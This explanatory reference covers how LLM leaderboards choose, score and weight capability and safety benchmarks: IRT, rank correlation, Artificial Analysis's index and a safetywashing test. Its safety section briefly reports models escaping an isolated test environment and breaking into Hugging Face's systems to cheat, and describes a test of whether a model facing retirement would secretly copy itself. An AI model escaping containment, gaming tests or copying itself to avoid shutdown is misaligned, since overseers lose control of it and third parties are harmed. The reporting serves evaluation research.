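# Choosing and combining capability and safety benchmarks for language model leaderboards

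## What a leaderboard suite consists of and what it is for

A language model leaderboard ranks language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by their results on a chosen collection of tests. Universities, companies and nonprofit groups run leaderboards, mostly as public websites, and add new models as developers release them. An engineer may consult one to find the cheapest model that writes decent code, a journalist to see who is ahead, and a regulator to get early warning of problems. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies and governments rely partly on such tests in decisions about releasing a model.

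The order of models on a leaderboard depends on its makers' decisions about which tests to include, what counts as a good answer, and how to combine many scores into one ranking. Different decisions can put the same models in a different order.

### From a single question to a ranking

The smallest unit of a leaderboard suite is the item, a single question or task that a model has to answer. A benchmark is a fixed set of items with a rule, called the metric, for scoring the answers. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, adds to this definition the phenomenon that the benchmark is meant to measure. Its example is GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give a short answer to each problem, and the metric is exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if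 it matches the stored one.

A suite is the set of benchmarks on which a leaderboard rests. An index is a single number that sums up a model's scores on several benchmarks, and many leaderboards sort their tables by one. Usage varies outside these definitions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), uses "evaluation" for one set of tasks, and notes that others call this a benchmark and keep "evaluation" for the whole activity of testing. (The Network brings together nine countries and the European Union.)

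Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, split the testing of a model into three steps and write them as one expression:

EVALUATE(m, Q) = AGGREGATE of SCORE(m, q), over all q in SELECT(Q)

Here m is the model, Q the benchmark and q an item. SELECT picks the items to use, SCORE gives each answer a number, and AGGREGATE combines those numbers into a single score. Ordinary accuracy is the simplest case. It uses every item, gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and takes the mean, so a model that gets 40 of 50 items right scores 80%.

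The makers of a leaderboard repeat the same steps one level up. They select benchmarks, score every model on each, and aggregate the results into an index. Their choice of benchmarks and weights can change the ranking even when the models stay the same. Suppose model A scores 90 on a coding benchmark and 40 on a science benchmark, while model B scores 70 and 55. A simple average puts A ahead, 65 to 62.5. If science counts double, B leads, 60 to 56.7. If the makers leave out coding, B leads, 55 to 40.

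### A short history

Public benchmarks predate chatbots. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives ImageNet, an image classification test from 2009, as an early modern example. In the language benchmarks that followed, researchers typically trained a model on part of the data and tested it on unseen data of the same kind. In 2018, GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) combined nine language tasks into one suite, averaged the scores and posted the ranking online. Systems passed its human baseline in about a year, and a harder successor, SuperGLUE, came out in 2019. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the leading models score so high that it no longer separates them. In late 2022, a Stanford center launched HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), which reported bias and toxicity alongside accuracy. HELM ranked models by mean win rate, the average share of other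 models that a model beats. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (Sayed and Schuldt, 2025) recounts how HELM has since grown into a family of leaderboards, including one for safety and one for medicine.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, started the Open LLM Leaderboard in 2023. It ran every model under the same conditions on six benchmarks: ARC Challenge, GSM8K, HellaSwag, MMLU, TruthfulQA and WinoGrande. These benchmarks also became saturated, and the organizers had to replace them. LMArena instead asked visitors to vote between the answers of two anonymous models and converted the votes into chess-style Elo ratings. In 2025 and 2026, composite indices became prominent, including the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI builds by merging 41 benchmarks into one scale. Researchers now use these ratings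 and indices to measure AI capability in their own studies. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capability, uses the Epoch index as its main measure and checks the results against LMArena ratings and the Artificial Analysis index.

### Three kinds of safety result

On a capability leaderboard, a higher score is better, but safety is harder to show in a single column of scores. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) distinguishes ordinary benchmarks, which describe how well a model performs, from safety benchmarks, which are normative and assess its potential to cause harm. But people use the phrase "safety result" for at least three different measurements.

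Dangerous capability is what a model could do to help cause serious harm, such as finding a way into a computer network. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* describes "maximal capability evaluations", which testers run before the developer adds guardrails. Testers look for the upper limit of the model's capability and may use any available tool, including further training, so a low score is reassuring.

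Propensity is what a model tends to do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, say that a model has a capability if it would usually succeed when it tried. A model may know how to teach someone to build a bioweapon but refrain from teaching them. General ability seems to be a poor guide to propensity. In *PropensityBench* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of the strongest harmful propensities and Claude 4 Sonnet had a much weaker one, although both had high LMArena ratings.

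Safeguards are the refusals, filters and other barriers that a developer uses to prevent deliberate misuse of a model. A safeguard test evaluates the product as people use it, so the Frontier Model Forum recommends repeating the test whenever the developer changes the safeguards or gives the model a new tool.

A model can have one of these properties without another. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that an obedient model may help a malicious user do harm, while a model that breaks rules to be helpful may not be dangerous at all. A single incident can also involve more than one property, such as the skill to break into a system and the inclination to do it. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems, where they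 obtained information that helped them cheat on the test.

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, measured several of these things in chemistry and biology on the same twelve commercial models: how much hazardous knowledge each model had, how well it resisted an automated attacker over many turns, and how usable its harmful answers were once it complied. Models with similar knowledge differed markedly in resistance, and the most resistant models did not give less usable content when they complied. Part of the resistance came from filters in the serving layer, outside the model, which in the most extreme case silently dropped 78.6% of exchanges. Jin and colleagues call the whole profile "dangerous capability", a wider use of the term than the one above. They do not add the measures together, because one is a statistical ability estimate, others are points on a grading rubric, and another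 is a proportion.

### Whether a score means what its label says

Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the property it is said to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers can't observe extraversion directly and use a questionnaire instead. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* gives two conditions: the property has to exist, and differences in the property have to cause the differences in scores, not just correlate with them.

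Suppose a benchmark of 100 arithmetic problems accepts answers only in a strict machine-readable format. Model A solves 90 problems but formats only 60 of those answers correctly. Model B solves 70 and formats them all correctly. B scores 70% and A scores 60%, so B ranks first even though A solved more problems. Such formatting rules are common, and Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of benchmarks require output in a specific structure.

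Only 53.4% of the benchmark papers in the review included any evidence of construct validity. Among papers that defined the phenomenon they measured, 47.8% used a definition that was open to dispute. This was especially common in alignment benchmarks, which have targets such as "harmlessness". These percentages are rough, because agreement was only moderate when a second reviewer checked 46 of the papers (a kappa of 0.524, where 1 would be perfect). The review also covered only conference papers, so it may have missed benchmarks that companies publish on their own.

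Safety benchmarks can differ widely from the situations they are meant to represent. Many describe a situation and ask the model what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young give the example of a short prompt in which a model learns that its developer will retire it tomorrow and has to say whether it would secretly copy itself. They contrast this with what an AI agent in that position would receive, which is news of its retirement mixed in with lunch plans, company announcements and a fire safety policy, along with tools that let it act. They argue that an answer to the short prompt is weak evidence of how the agent would behave, but concede that their own evidence is preliminary and that the question remains empirical.

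### Comparing two rankings

Researchers often check a benchmark by asking whether it orders models in the same way as another. Rank correlation expresses this as a number from −1 to 1, where 1 means identical orders, 0 means no relation, and −1 means that one order is the reverse of the other. The usual version, Spearman's, is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks (the formula assumes no ties). Take four models that finish 1, 2, 3, 4 on one benchmark and 2, 1, 3, 4 on another. Two models have moved by one place, so Σd² is 2, and ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

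Rank correlations between scores vary widely in practice. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.97, over 118 model versions, between the Epoch index and another capability index built from different benchmarks. The two indexes rank the models almost identically, but a high correlation is easier to reach when the models range from very weak to very strong, and the indexes could still order the top five differently. Jin and colleagues found correlations of only 0.326 to 0.557 among their knowledge, resistance and severity scores. Twelve models are too few to estimate these correlations precisely, and they interpret the results as a sign that the scores measure distinct properties, not as proof of independence.

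### Item response theory

Accuracy gives every item the same weight, whether it is trivial, fiendish or plain wrong. Item response theory (IRT), which grew up in educational testing, is a family of statistical models that estimate the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each item from the same table of answers. In the two-parameter version, the probability of a correct answer is

P = σ(a(θ − b)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

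The language model's ability is θ, the item's difficulty is b, and a is the item's discrimination, or how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and it equals one half when ability matches difficulty.

If two models with abilities 1 and 0 answer an item with difficulty 0 and discrimination a = 1, their probabilities of answering correctly are 73% and 50%. If a = 2, the probabilities are 88% and 50%, so the item gives better evidence about which model is stronger.

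To fit the formula, a program searches for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that best explain the answers in the table. Correct answers on high-discrimination items then count for more than correct answers on low-discrimination ones. This reduces the effect of faulty items, since Hofmann and colleagues found that many low-discrimination items had wrong answer keys. Because the formula accounts for difficulty separately, researchers can also compare a model tested on hard items with one tested on easy items. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) treats whole benchmarks as items, which allows it to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks.

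This convenience depends on a strong assumption. The formula gives a model with higher ability a better chance on every item, as *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) makes explicit. Real models, however, have specialties. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number cannot fully capture capability. In their data, for example, Claude models did better than the fit predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Hofmann and colleagues got worse results from a single ability scale across all six Open LLM Leaderboard benchmarks than from a separate scale for each, but their experiments followed models during training, so the result may not apply to finished models.

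### Two meanings of "anchor"

Abilities and difficulties in IRT have no natural zero, because adding 5 to all of them leaves every predicted probability the same. Someone has to fix the scale by convention, much as the Celsius scale used the freezing and boiling points of water. A scale anchor is a benchmark or model whose value is set this way so that people can read all other values against it. Papers on AI testing mostly use "anchor" in this sense. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and calls them anchor models. Ho and colleagues use a benchmark instead, giving WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, a difficulty of zero.

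Several papers use the word "anchor" for related ideas. The "anchor set" in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) is a bank of items with known difficulties, to which researchers can attach new items later. In educational testing, anchors are the questions or examinees that two versions of an exam have in common. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025), the language models themselves serve as this link, since every model can answer every item. tinyBenchmarks, a method for shrinking benchmarks, uses the term more loosely. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) applies the method by sorting items into 100 clusters according to which models get them right and keeping the most central item of each cluster as its "anchor".

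Discussing what belongs in a suite requires a different sense of "anchor" from these. A capability anchor is a benchmark that a leaderboard's makers choose to define "capable" on that leaderboard, and a safety anchor does the same for "safe". Both are working terms of this reference, not of the field. The difference in sense matters because WinoGrande can keep a scale fixed without anyone thinking that it defines capability. But if a leaderboard's only safety benchmark counts refusals, "safe" means refusing on that leaderboard, whatever its makers intended.

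### Four uses that need different suites

The choice of benchmarks depends on what the ranking is for. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to settle the purpose first, because it also affects scoring and reporting. NIST, the American standards agency, gives the same advice in the draft guidance it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which begins with objectives and the selection of benchmarks.

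A hospital that wants a model to summarize patient notes needs benchmark tasks that resemble its own work, not competition mathematics, and figures for cost and speed. MedHELM, the medical branch of HELM, covers 121 clinical tasks with 35 benchmarks for such buyers. But Sayed and Schuldt treat the ranking as only half of the choice, and the developer's stated limitations and intended uses as part of the other half. On safety, the hospital should worry about over-refusal, which means refusing a harmless request, such as an emergency doctor's question about an overdose, because it resembles a harmful one.

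Somebody who wants to measure AI progress over several years needs general tests that span an enormous range of difficulty, with the old ones still in the suite. Ho and colleagues point out that early GPT models would all score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, even though some were far more capable than others, while strong recent models would all score very highly on WinoGrande. Only a chain of overlapping benchmarks can put early and recent models on the same scale. The resulting number is of limited help to a buyer. Epoch AI warns that the absolute values of its index are meaningless and that only comparisons between models are informative.

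An average is a poor tool for monitoring risk, because a model that was good at designing pathogens and mediocre at everything else would still have a mediocre mean score. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* (2025) accordingly lists cyber security, biology and chemistry, autonomous behavior and safeguards as separate areas of the British government's testing, and Concordia AI runs a public monitor for a similar purpose. CSIS wants such tests to measure how much closer a model brings a particular actor to a particular harm. It cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. However, a laboratory trial with 153 participants, which used models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on completing the multistage work itself. Newer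 models might do better, but a suite that contained only the written test would have overstated how much the mid-2025 models helped in the laboratory.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades companies, which means assessing policies, staff and disclosure records that don't show up in a model's answers. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) argues from an exploratory audit of ten models that capability, robustness of behavior and openness about governance should be reported in separate columns, not merged into one safety score. The audit relied on public documents, so a company that publishes little is hard to grade by this method. Benchmarks can fill some of those columns, but they cannot show whether a company has a plan for when one of its models scores alarmingly high on a test of dangerous capability.

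## Choosing the capability benchmarks

Leaderboard makers have hundreds of existing benchmarks to choose from. Once they know what the ranking is for, they can narrow these down by checking the same things about each candidate, in this order: whether its tasks match the purpose, whether the best model still has room to improve, whether the scores separate models, whether test items could have leaked into training data, whether the grading is reliable, what a run costs, and what the benchmark adds to those already chosen. Relevance comes first because a well-built test of the wrong skill is useless. What a benchmark adds comes last because it depends on the rest of the suite.

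Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, has had to answer these questions repeatedly, changing the set of benchmarks behind its Intelligence Index five times in 2026.

### Relevance to the purpose

Bean and colleagues started from 46,114 papers at six leading conferences, narrowed them to 445 that introduced a benchmark, and had 29 experts record how each benchmark worked. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a correct database query, while 40.7% used constructed tasks, such as answering questions about what the speakers in a fictional conversation believe. In 12.3% of the benchmarks, all the items came from data that was easy to get, which can skew a test. For example, AIME, a school mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to handle on paper. Bean and colleagues point out that a test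 built only from such problems would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

Models' wrong answers often reveal that a benchmark isn't measuring the intended capability, which is rarely visible in a table of scores. If models mostly fail because they misread the question or break a formatting rule, the benchmark is partly measuring something else. Bean and colleagues recommend analyzing errors for this reason, and they note that GSM8K's creators did not. They still consider GSM8K generally valid for grade-school mathematics, but find its validity less clear as a measure of logical reasoning. GSM8K could therefore suit a tutoring company but be a poor choice for ranking models by reasoning ability.

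Splitting a benchmark into its parts can also show where models differ. HLE-Diamond consists of 1,000 expert-level academic questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. In Artificial Analysis's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% and GPT-6 Astra 64%. Both got 78% on the reasoning half, so the whole difference came from the knowledge half, where they scored 58% and 50%. These results give no basis for choosing between the two models on reasoning alone.

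### Room to improve and power to separate

Saturation is easy to recognize when top scores are close to 100%. On the 2025 edition of AIME, GPT-5.2 scored 96.88% and Gemini 3 Pro Preview 96.68%, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*. But models can also cluster well below 100%, for instance because some answer keys are wrong. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied saturation in 60 widely used benchmarks. Ulurmak and Kurban report that 29 had high or very high saturation, judged by how closely the top models cluster. A benchmark's age only weakly predicted saturation, with a rate of 54.5% among benchmarks more than five years old and 42.9% among those less than two years old.

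A benchmark can also be too hard. When Artificial Analysis added CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, in January 2026, the best model solved 11.6% of them. Several models solved none, so the benchmark could not rank them against each other.

A benchmark's room for improvement also depends on its scoring rule. Under an all-or-nothing rule, a model that gets most things right can still score low. GDP.pdf contains questions about long professional documents and gives credit only if an answer meets every criterion on a list, with about 13 criteria per task. The best model passes 33% of the time. A model that met each criterion with a probability of 92%, independently of the others, would meet all 13 about a third of the time (0.92¹³ ≈ 0.34). This comparison is rough because real criteria are not independent.

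A benchmark may not separate models even when they all have room to improve on it. On FrontierCode 2.0, a test of changes to real software, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 all score 42%. A benchmark may also separate some models and not others. On Terminal-Bench-Science, the leading models score around 60%, while most open-weights models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download) score under 10%. This makes the benchmark useful for comparing the leading models with the rest, but much less useful for choosing among open-weights models.

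The fewer items a benchmark has, the larger the difference between two models' scores must be to mean anything. In a benchmark with 66 tasks, each task is worth 1.5 percentage points, so a one-point lead is less than one task. Only 16.0% of the benchmark papers reviewed by Bean and colleagues used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, so a leaderboard's makers will often have to calculate margins of error themselves.

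### Leaked items and unreliable grading

If test items appear in a model's training data, which researchers call contamination, the model may reproduce memorized answers instead of solving the problems. A drop in scores on newly written items of the same kind is a sign of contamination, and Bean and colleagues cite such a drop for GSM8K. They recommend checking for leaks when creating a benchmark and keeping some items secret. However, outsiders cannot inspect secret items for mistakes, and researchers learn less from a test that they can't download.

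Agents, which are models that use tools over many steps, can also look up answers during the test. FrontierCode's grading software scans the record of each attempt and gives a zero if the model looked up the solution.

A simple way to check grading is to grade the same answers again by another method. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the models that graded three of its benchmarks and updated a fourth benchmark's tasks and grader. Most models moved by less than one point on the index, but Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7. Only three points separated first place from third in the October version of the index, so a change of that size could affect the ranking. Some errors came from a time limit rather than the grader's judgment. SciCode, a test of scientific programming, failed correct programs that took more than 60 seconds to run until Artificial Analysis raised the limit to 300.

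Exact matching avoids some of these problems, and 81.3% of the benchmarks in the review used it at least partly. It doesn't work for a business report, because many different answers could be good. For AA-Briefcase, which tests this kind of work, Artificial Analysis uses judge models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to reduce bias in favor of a judge's own model family. Scores from different judges may not be comparable. Surge AI, which created GDP.pdf, uses a different judge from Artificial Analysis and feeds documents to the models differently, so the two companies' results cannot go in the same column.

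### What a run costs

An expensive benchmark tends to leave some models without scores, or with a single attempt where others have several. Testers may also use cheaper settings, which can change the ranking. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 58 on version 5 of the Intelligence Index at maximum effort, at a cost of $10.04 per task. At low effort, it scores 35 and costs $0.98 per task. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 scores 36 at maximum effort, so a leaderboard that ran Opus at low effort and Haiku at maximum effort would rank Haiku higher.

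Effort settings affect scores more now that the suite has changed. GPT-6.1 Sol's scores at its lowest and highest settings differed by 10 points on version 4.3 of the index and by 20 on version 5. A leaderboard should therefore show the effort setting beside each score and budget for the highest setting it intends to rank.

### What a benchmark adds

Psychologists expect tests of the same property to agree (convergent validity) and tests of different properties to agree less (discriminant validity). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies this to mathematics: if MATH, FrontierMath, AIME 2024 and MathBench all measure mathematical reasoning, their scores should agree to some extent. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) takes the same approach to 56 benchmarks. Most benchmark creators don't supply this evidence. Only 35.2% of the papers that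 Bean and colleagues reviewed compared the new benchmark with others of its kind.

A rank correlation near 1 between a candidate benchmark and one already in the suite is a warning that adding the candidate could unintentionally give one skill extra weight. For example, if an index averages four benchmarks and two of them give every model the same score, the suite covers only three skills, and one of them makes up half of the index.

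A low correlation is harder to interpret. The new benchmark may measure a different skill, or its scores may be noisy because of faulty items and unreliable grading. This step should therefore follow the others, since noise is a less likely explanation once a benchmark has passed them.

### BenchRisk as a checklist

McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) offer a more detailed screening tool, BenchRisk, in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*. They reviewed the public documentation of 26 benchmarks and listed 57 ways a benchmark could mislead a decision-maker, along with 196 measures that reduce the risk. The failures fall under five headings: comprehensiveness, intelligibility, consistency, correctness and longevity.

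BenchRisk gives each possible failure a severity between 0 and 1 and initially assumes it is certain to happen. A benchmark earns points for the risk its protective measures remove, where risk is severity times likelihood. For example, developers may be able to run the test as often as they like, a failure with a severity of 0.8. AILuminate, a safety benchmark, restricts access, which BenchRisk counts as a 70% cut in likelihood. The remaining risk is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, so AILuminate earns 0.56 points. WinoGrande has no such restriction and earns no points for this failure. A second measure would reduce the remaining likelihood, so two measures that each halve it would leave a quarter.

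All 26 benchmarks carried significant risk under at least one heading. Stanford AIMS Lab's *BenchRisk* lists their average scores on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores range from 0.115 to 0.706, and only two are above 0.5. These scores depend on expert estimates of severity and likelihood. When five co-authors separately scored BBQ, a social bias benchmark, they all agreed on 117 of the 196 measures, which is moderate agreement (kappa = 0.53).

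BenchRisk's catalogue of 57 failures is probably more useful than its score, because a leaderboard's makers can go through it and pick out the failures that matter for their purpose. McGregor and colleagues say that not every benchmark should adopt every measure, since a freely downloadable test may do more for research than a protected one. BenchRisk assesses benchmarks from their documentation, so the makers still need models' actual scores to see whether current models score about the same or whether two benchmarks overlap.

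### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Version 5.0.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, from November 2026, is a weighted average of nine benchmarks. Artificial Analysis has since moved to version 5.0.2, which also has nine. The benchmarks are grouped into knowledge work, coding, science and general, and each category counts for 25%.

| Category | Benchmark | Weight | Items × attempts | What the model does | Private items or answers |
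|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | 15% | 91 × 1 | Produces files for multi-week business projects | Yes |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | 5% | 657 × 1 | Automates work across simulated business apps | Yes |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | 5% | 100 × 5 | Answers questions from long professional documents | No |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 132 × 3 | Changes the code of real open-source projects | Yes |
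| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 66 × 3 | Completes computing tasks by typing commands | No |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 15% | 70 × 3 | Carries out research tasks by typing commands | No |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | 40 × 5 | Solves research-level physics problems | Yes |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 15% | 3,000 × 1 | Answers factual questions or declines to | Yes |
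| General | HLE-Diamond | 10% | 1,000 × 1 | Answers expert-level academic questions | No |

The suite is mostly in English and mostly text. Its makers say it may not suit every use, but they are confident that it is a more useful overall comparison than any other existing metric.

Five of the nine benchmarks keep their items or answers private, and together they carry 60% of the weight. AA-Omniscience contributes two scores, one for accuracy (10% of the weight) and one for avoiding hallucination (5%). Hallucination here means giving a wrong answer instead of declining to answer.

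### What changed between versions 4.0 and 5.0

In January 2026, Artificial Analysis released version 4.0 of its Intelligence Index, which dropped MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench. These test general knowledge, competition mathematics and competition programming, respectively. VentureBeat noted that AI companies had long cited all three in their marketing. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* gives saturation as the main reason for the change and suggests that leaked test items may have contributed to it. The article discloses that the AI educator Andrew Ng has invested in Artificial Analysis. The replacements were AA-Omniscience, CritPt and GDPval-AA, the last of which has models produce documents and spreadsheets like those office workers make.

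In June, version 4.1 dropped IFBench, a test of following instructions, because it no longer distinguished the best models well enough. Artificial Analysis also moved to newer editions of Terminal-Bench and of τ-Bench, a test of customer service agents, to get harder tasks and separate models better. GDPval-AA received the largest weight, 20%.

Two interim versions followed in September. Artificial Analysis said it had held back changes to keep the index stable, but models were now improving too fast to wait for version 5. In version 4.2, it removed GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that it considered saturated, and added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf. These changes doubled the weight of benchmarks with private items or answers to 40%. Version 4.3 added Terminal-Bench 4.0 and replaced the three-month-old τ³-Banking test with AutomationBench-AA. Artificial Analysis said it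 wanted more realistic tasks, less gaming and less saturation.

Version 5.0, in October, added FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench-Science, and replaced Humanity's Last Exam with HLE-Diamond, a cleaned-up selection of its questions. It removed SciCode, the long-document test AA-LCR, and GDPval-AA. Artificial Analysis did not explain these three removals in its announcement, even though GDPval-AA had carried the most weight four months earlier. Four of the ten benchmarks in version 4.0 remained in version 5.0, all in changed form.

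Removing problems that leading models already solve leaves a saturated benchmark with room for scores to improve, but it can create a smaller problem by hiding the weaknesses of other models. Artificial Analysis took the 70 problems of CritPt v2 and removed the 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. Suppose one of those seven models and a newcomer each solve 20 of the remaining 40 problems. They tie on this subset, but if the newcomer would have failed six of the 30 removed problems, it would have trailed 44 to 50 on the full set.

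### Equal weights and unequal influence

Terminal-Bench 4.0 counts under coding and Terminal-Bench-Science under science, but together they make up 25% of the index, as much as a whole category. Artificial Analysis runs both with the same agent software and gives credit for a task only if all its tests pass. More broadly, five of the nine benchmarks, with a combined weight of 65%, have the model run code or commands in an isolated computing environment, so a model that does this poorly would lose points in three of the four categories.

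Two benchmarks that share methods can still measure different abilities. Kimi K3.1 Pro leads Terminal-Bench 4.0 with 67% but gets only 34% on Terminal-Bench-Science, 29 points behind GPT-6 Astra. That gap is about 20 tasks out of 70, too large to be explained by a few lucky attempts. The scientific tasks require something that the general computing tasks don't, at least for this model. Rank correlations across all the models would show whether Kimi is an exception.

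Equal weights don't give benchmarks equal influence either, because a benchmark with widely spread scores moves the index more. Terminal-Bench-Science and FrontierCode each have a weight of 15%. Claude Opus 5.5 leads DeepSeek V4.1 Flash by 46 points on Terminal-Bench-Science (59% to 13%) and by 18 on FrontierCode (46% to 28%). Terminal-Bench-Science therefore contributes 6.9 points to the 26-point gap between the two models on the index, over a quarter of it, while FrontierCode contributes 2.7 points, about a tenth. The same applies to categories, whose equal weights of 25% equalize only the maximum each can contribute.

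This may be reasonable if the models differ more in scientific work than in coding. But spread also depends on the difficulty of the items and the scoring method. AA-Briefcase produces Elo ratings, which don't convert naturally to percentages, so Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000. The leading model's rating of 1,812 becomes 65.6%, and a 100-point Elo lead is worth 0.75 points on the index. Dividing by 1,000 instead would double the value of that lead, as long as the scores stayed within the limits of the scale, without changing the official weight. Formulas that even out the spread are part of combining scores, but a suite's makers can check for lopsided influence while choosing benchmarks.

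The choice of suite affects what people conclude. In version 4.3 of the index, the best open-weights model was 3 points behind the leader. In version 5 the gap was 12 points, and it was widest on HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, both new to the index. At least part of the increase came from the change in tests, so a reader comparing the two gaps might overestimate how far open models had fallen behind.

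### A few benchmarks or many

A small suite may be enough because capable models tend to do well on many different tasks. The close agreement between the Epoch index and a rival index built from different benchmarks suggests this. If most benchmarks rank models in nearly the same order, a few good ones could produce that ranking for much less money, and their makers could spend the savings on repeated attempts and better grading.

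Efficient benchmarking goes further by shrinking the benchmarks themselves. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) describes the problem in two stages. Researchers first choose a small subset of items using a group of "source" models whose results on every item are known. They then fit a formula that predicts a model's full score from its answers to that subset.

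Existing methods choose items in different ways. Anchor Points clusters them and keeps the central ones, much as tinyBenchmarks does. metabench uses item response theory to find items that are informative at different levels of ability, drawn from several benchmarks at once. Bowyer and colleagues use an older statistical technique that picks one item at a time, each time choosing the item with the highest value of

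relevance / redundancy = I(q, S) / average of I(q, q′)

Here I is mutual information, a measure of how much you can learn about one quantity from another. S is the full score, q is the candidate item, and q′ stands for each item already chosen. For example, four models might have full scores of 80, 70, 40 and 30. The first two solve items 1 and 2, and the first and third solve item 3. After item 1 is chosen, item 2 adds no information because the same models solve both. Item 3 is more useful because items 1 and 3 together give each model a different pattern of answers.

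Bowyer and colleagues use ridge regression for the prediction, which gives each chosen item a weight but penalizes large weights so that a few odd results don't dominate. A more flexible version also accounts for pairs of items. They tested the methods on results from the Open LLM Leaderboard (448 models) and HELM Lite (about 80). With 30 source models and 5% of the items, their approach predicted both scores and rankings better than the earlier methods. It did worse with very few source models, and on summarization tasks with graded scores it did not consistently beat trying 10,000 random subsets and keeping the best.

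These results support small suites less strongly than they seem to. The method works best when the new model resembles the source models, as when a developer repeatedly tests one model during training. Its predictions tend to be too high for the weakest models and too low for the strongest, and once a model solves every item in the subset, the subset can't measure how much more it could do. Bowyer and colleagues therefore advise against using the subsets for models significantly better or worse than the source models. A public leaderboard attracts most attention when a new model beats all the old ones, which is when a subset is least reliable. Developers could also easily train their models on a short, fixed list of items.

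Readers also learn little about specialized models from a prediction of the total. Six models each lead at least one of the nine benchmarks in version 5 of the Intelligence Index. Some of those leads may be luck, because several of the benchmarks have fewer than 150 tasks, but Kimi's uneven results on the two Terminal-Bench tests suggest that some differences are real. If the suite had included only one of those two tests, Kimi would have looked either excellent or mediocre, depending on which one it was.

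Users' needs differ even more than the models do. Artificial Analysis runs a multilingual index covering 16 languages, a cyber defense index that combines three benchmarks of finding and fixing security flaws (Artificial Analysis, 2026), and a six-part index for models that make decisions about documents such as receipts and résumés. None of these counts toward its main index.

The better argument for using many benchmarks therefore supports publishing many results, but not necessarily averaging them all. For a general ranking, a few benchmarks that pass every screening step may be enough if someone regularly checks them against a wider set. Buyers need to see the score on each benchmark. For example, Gemini 4 Argon is eight points behind the leader on the Intelligence Index but has the top score on AutomationBench-AA, at 78%, and a company that wants to automate its invoices should probably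 look at that benchmark first.

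## Testing whether a safety benchmark only measures capability

A leaderboard's safety column may rank models in almost the same order as its capability column. For example, if a truthfulness benchmark consists of factual questions, a model that knows more facts will score higher even if its developer did nothing to make it honest. Readers will then treat the safety and capability scores as two separate results when both measure the same thing.

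In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to test whether a safety benchmark only measures capability. They ran many models on ordinary capability benchmarks, combined each model's results into one capability score, and checked how closely each safety benchmark correlated with that score.

### Building the capability score

The test starts with a table that has one row per model and one column per capability benchmark. Since benchmarks differ in difficulty and spread, the researchers rescale each column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Principal component analysis then finds the weighted sum of the columns on which the models differ most. This sum is the first principal component, and a model's value on it is its capability score:

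capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_b z_b

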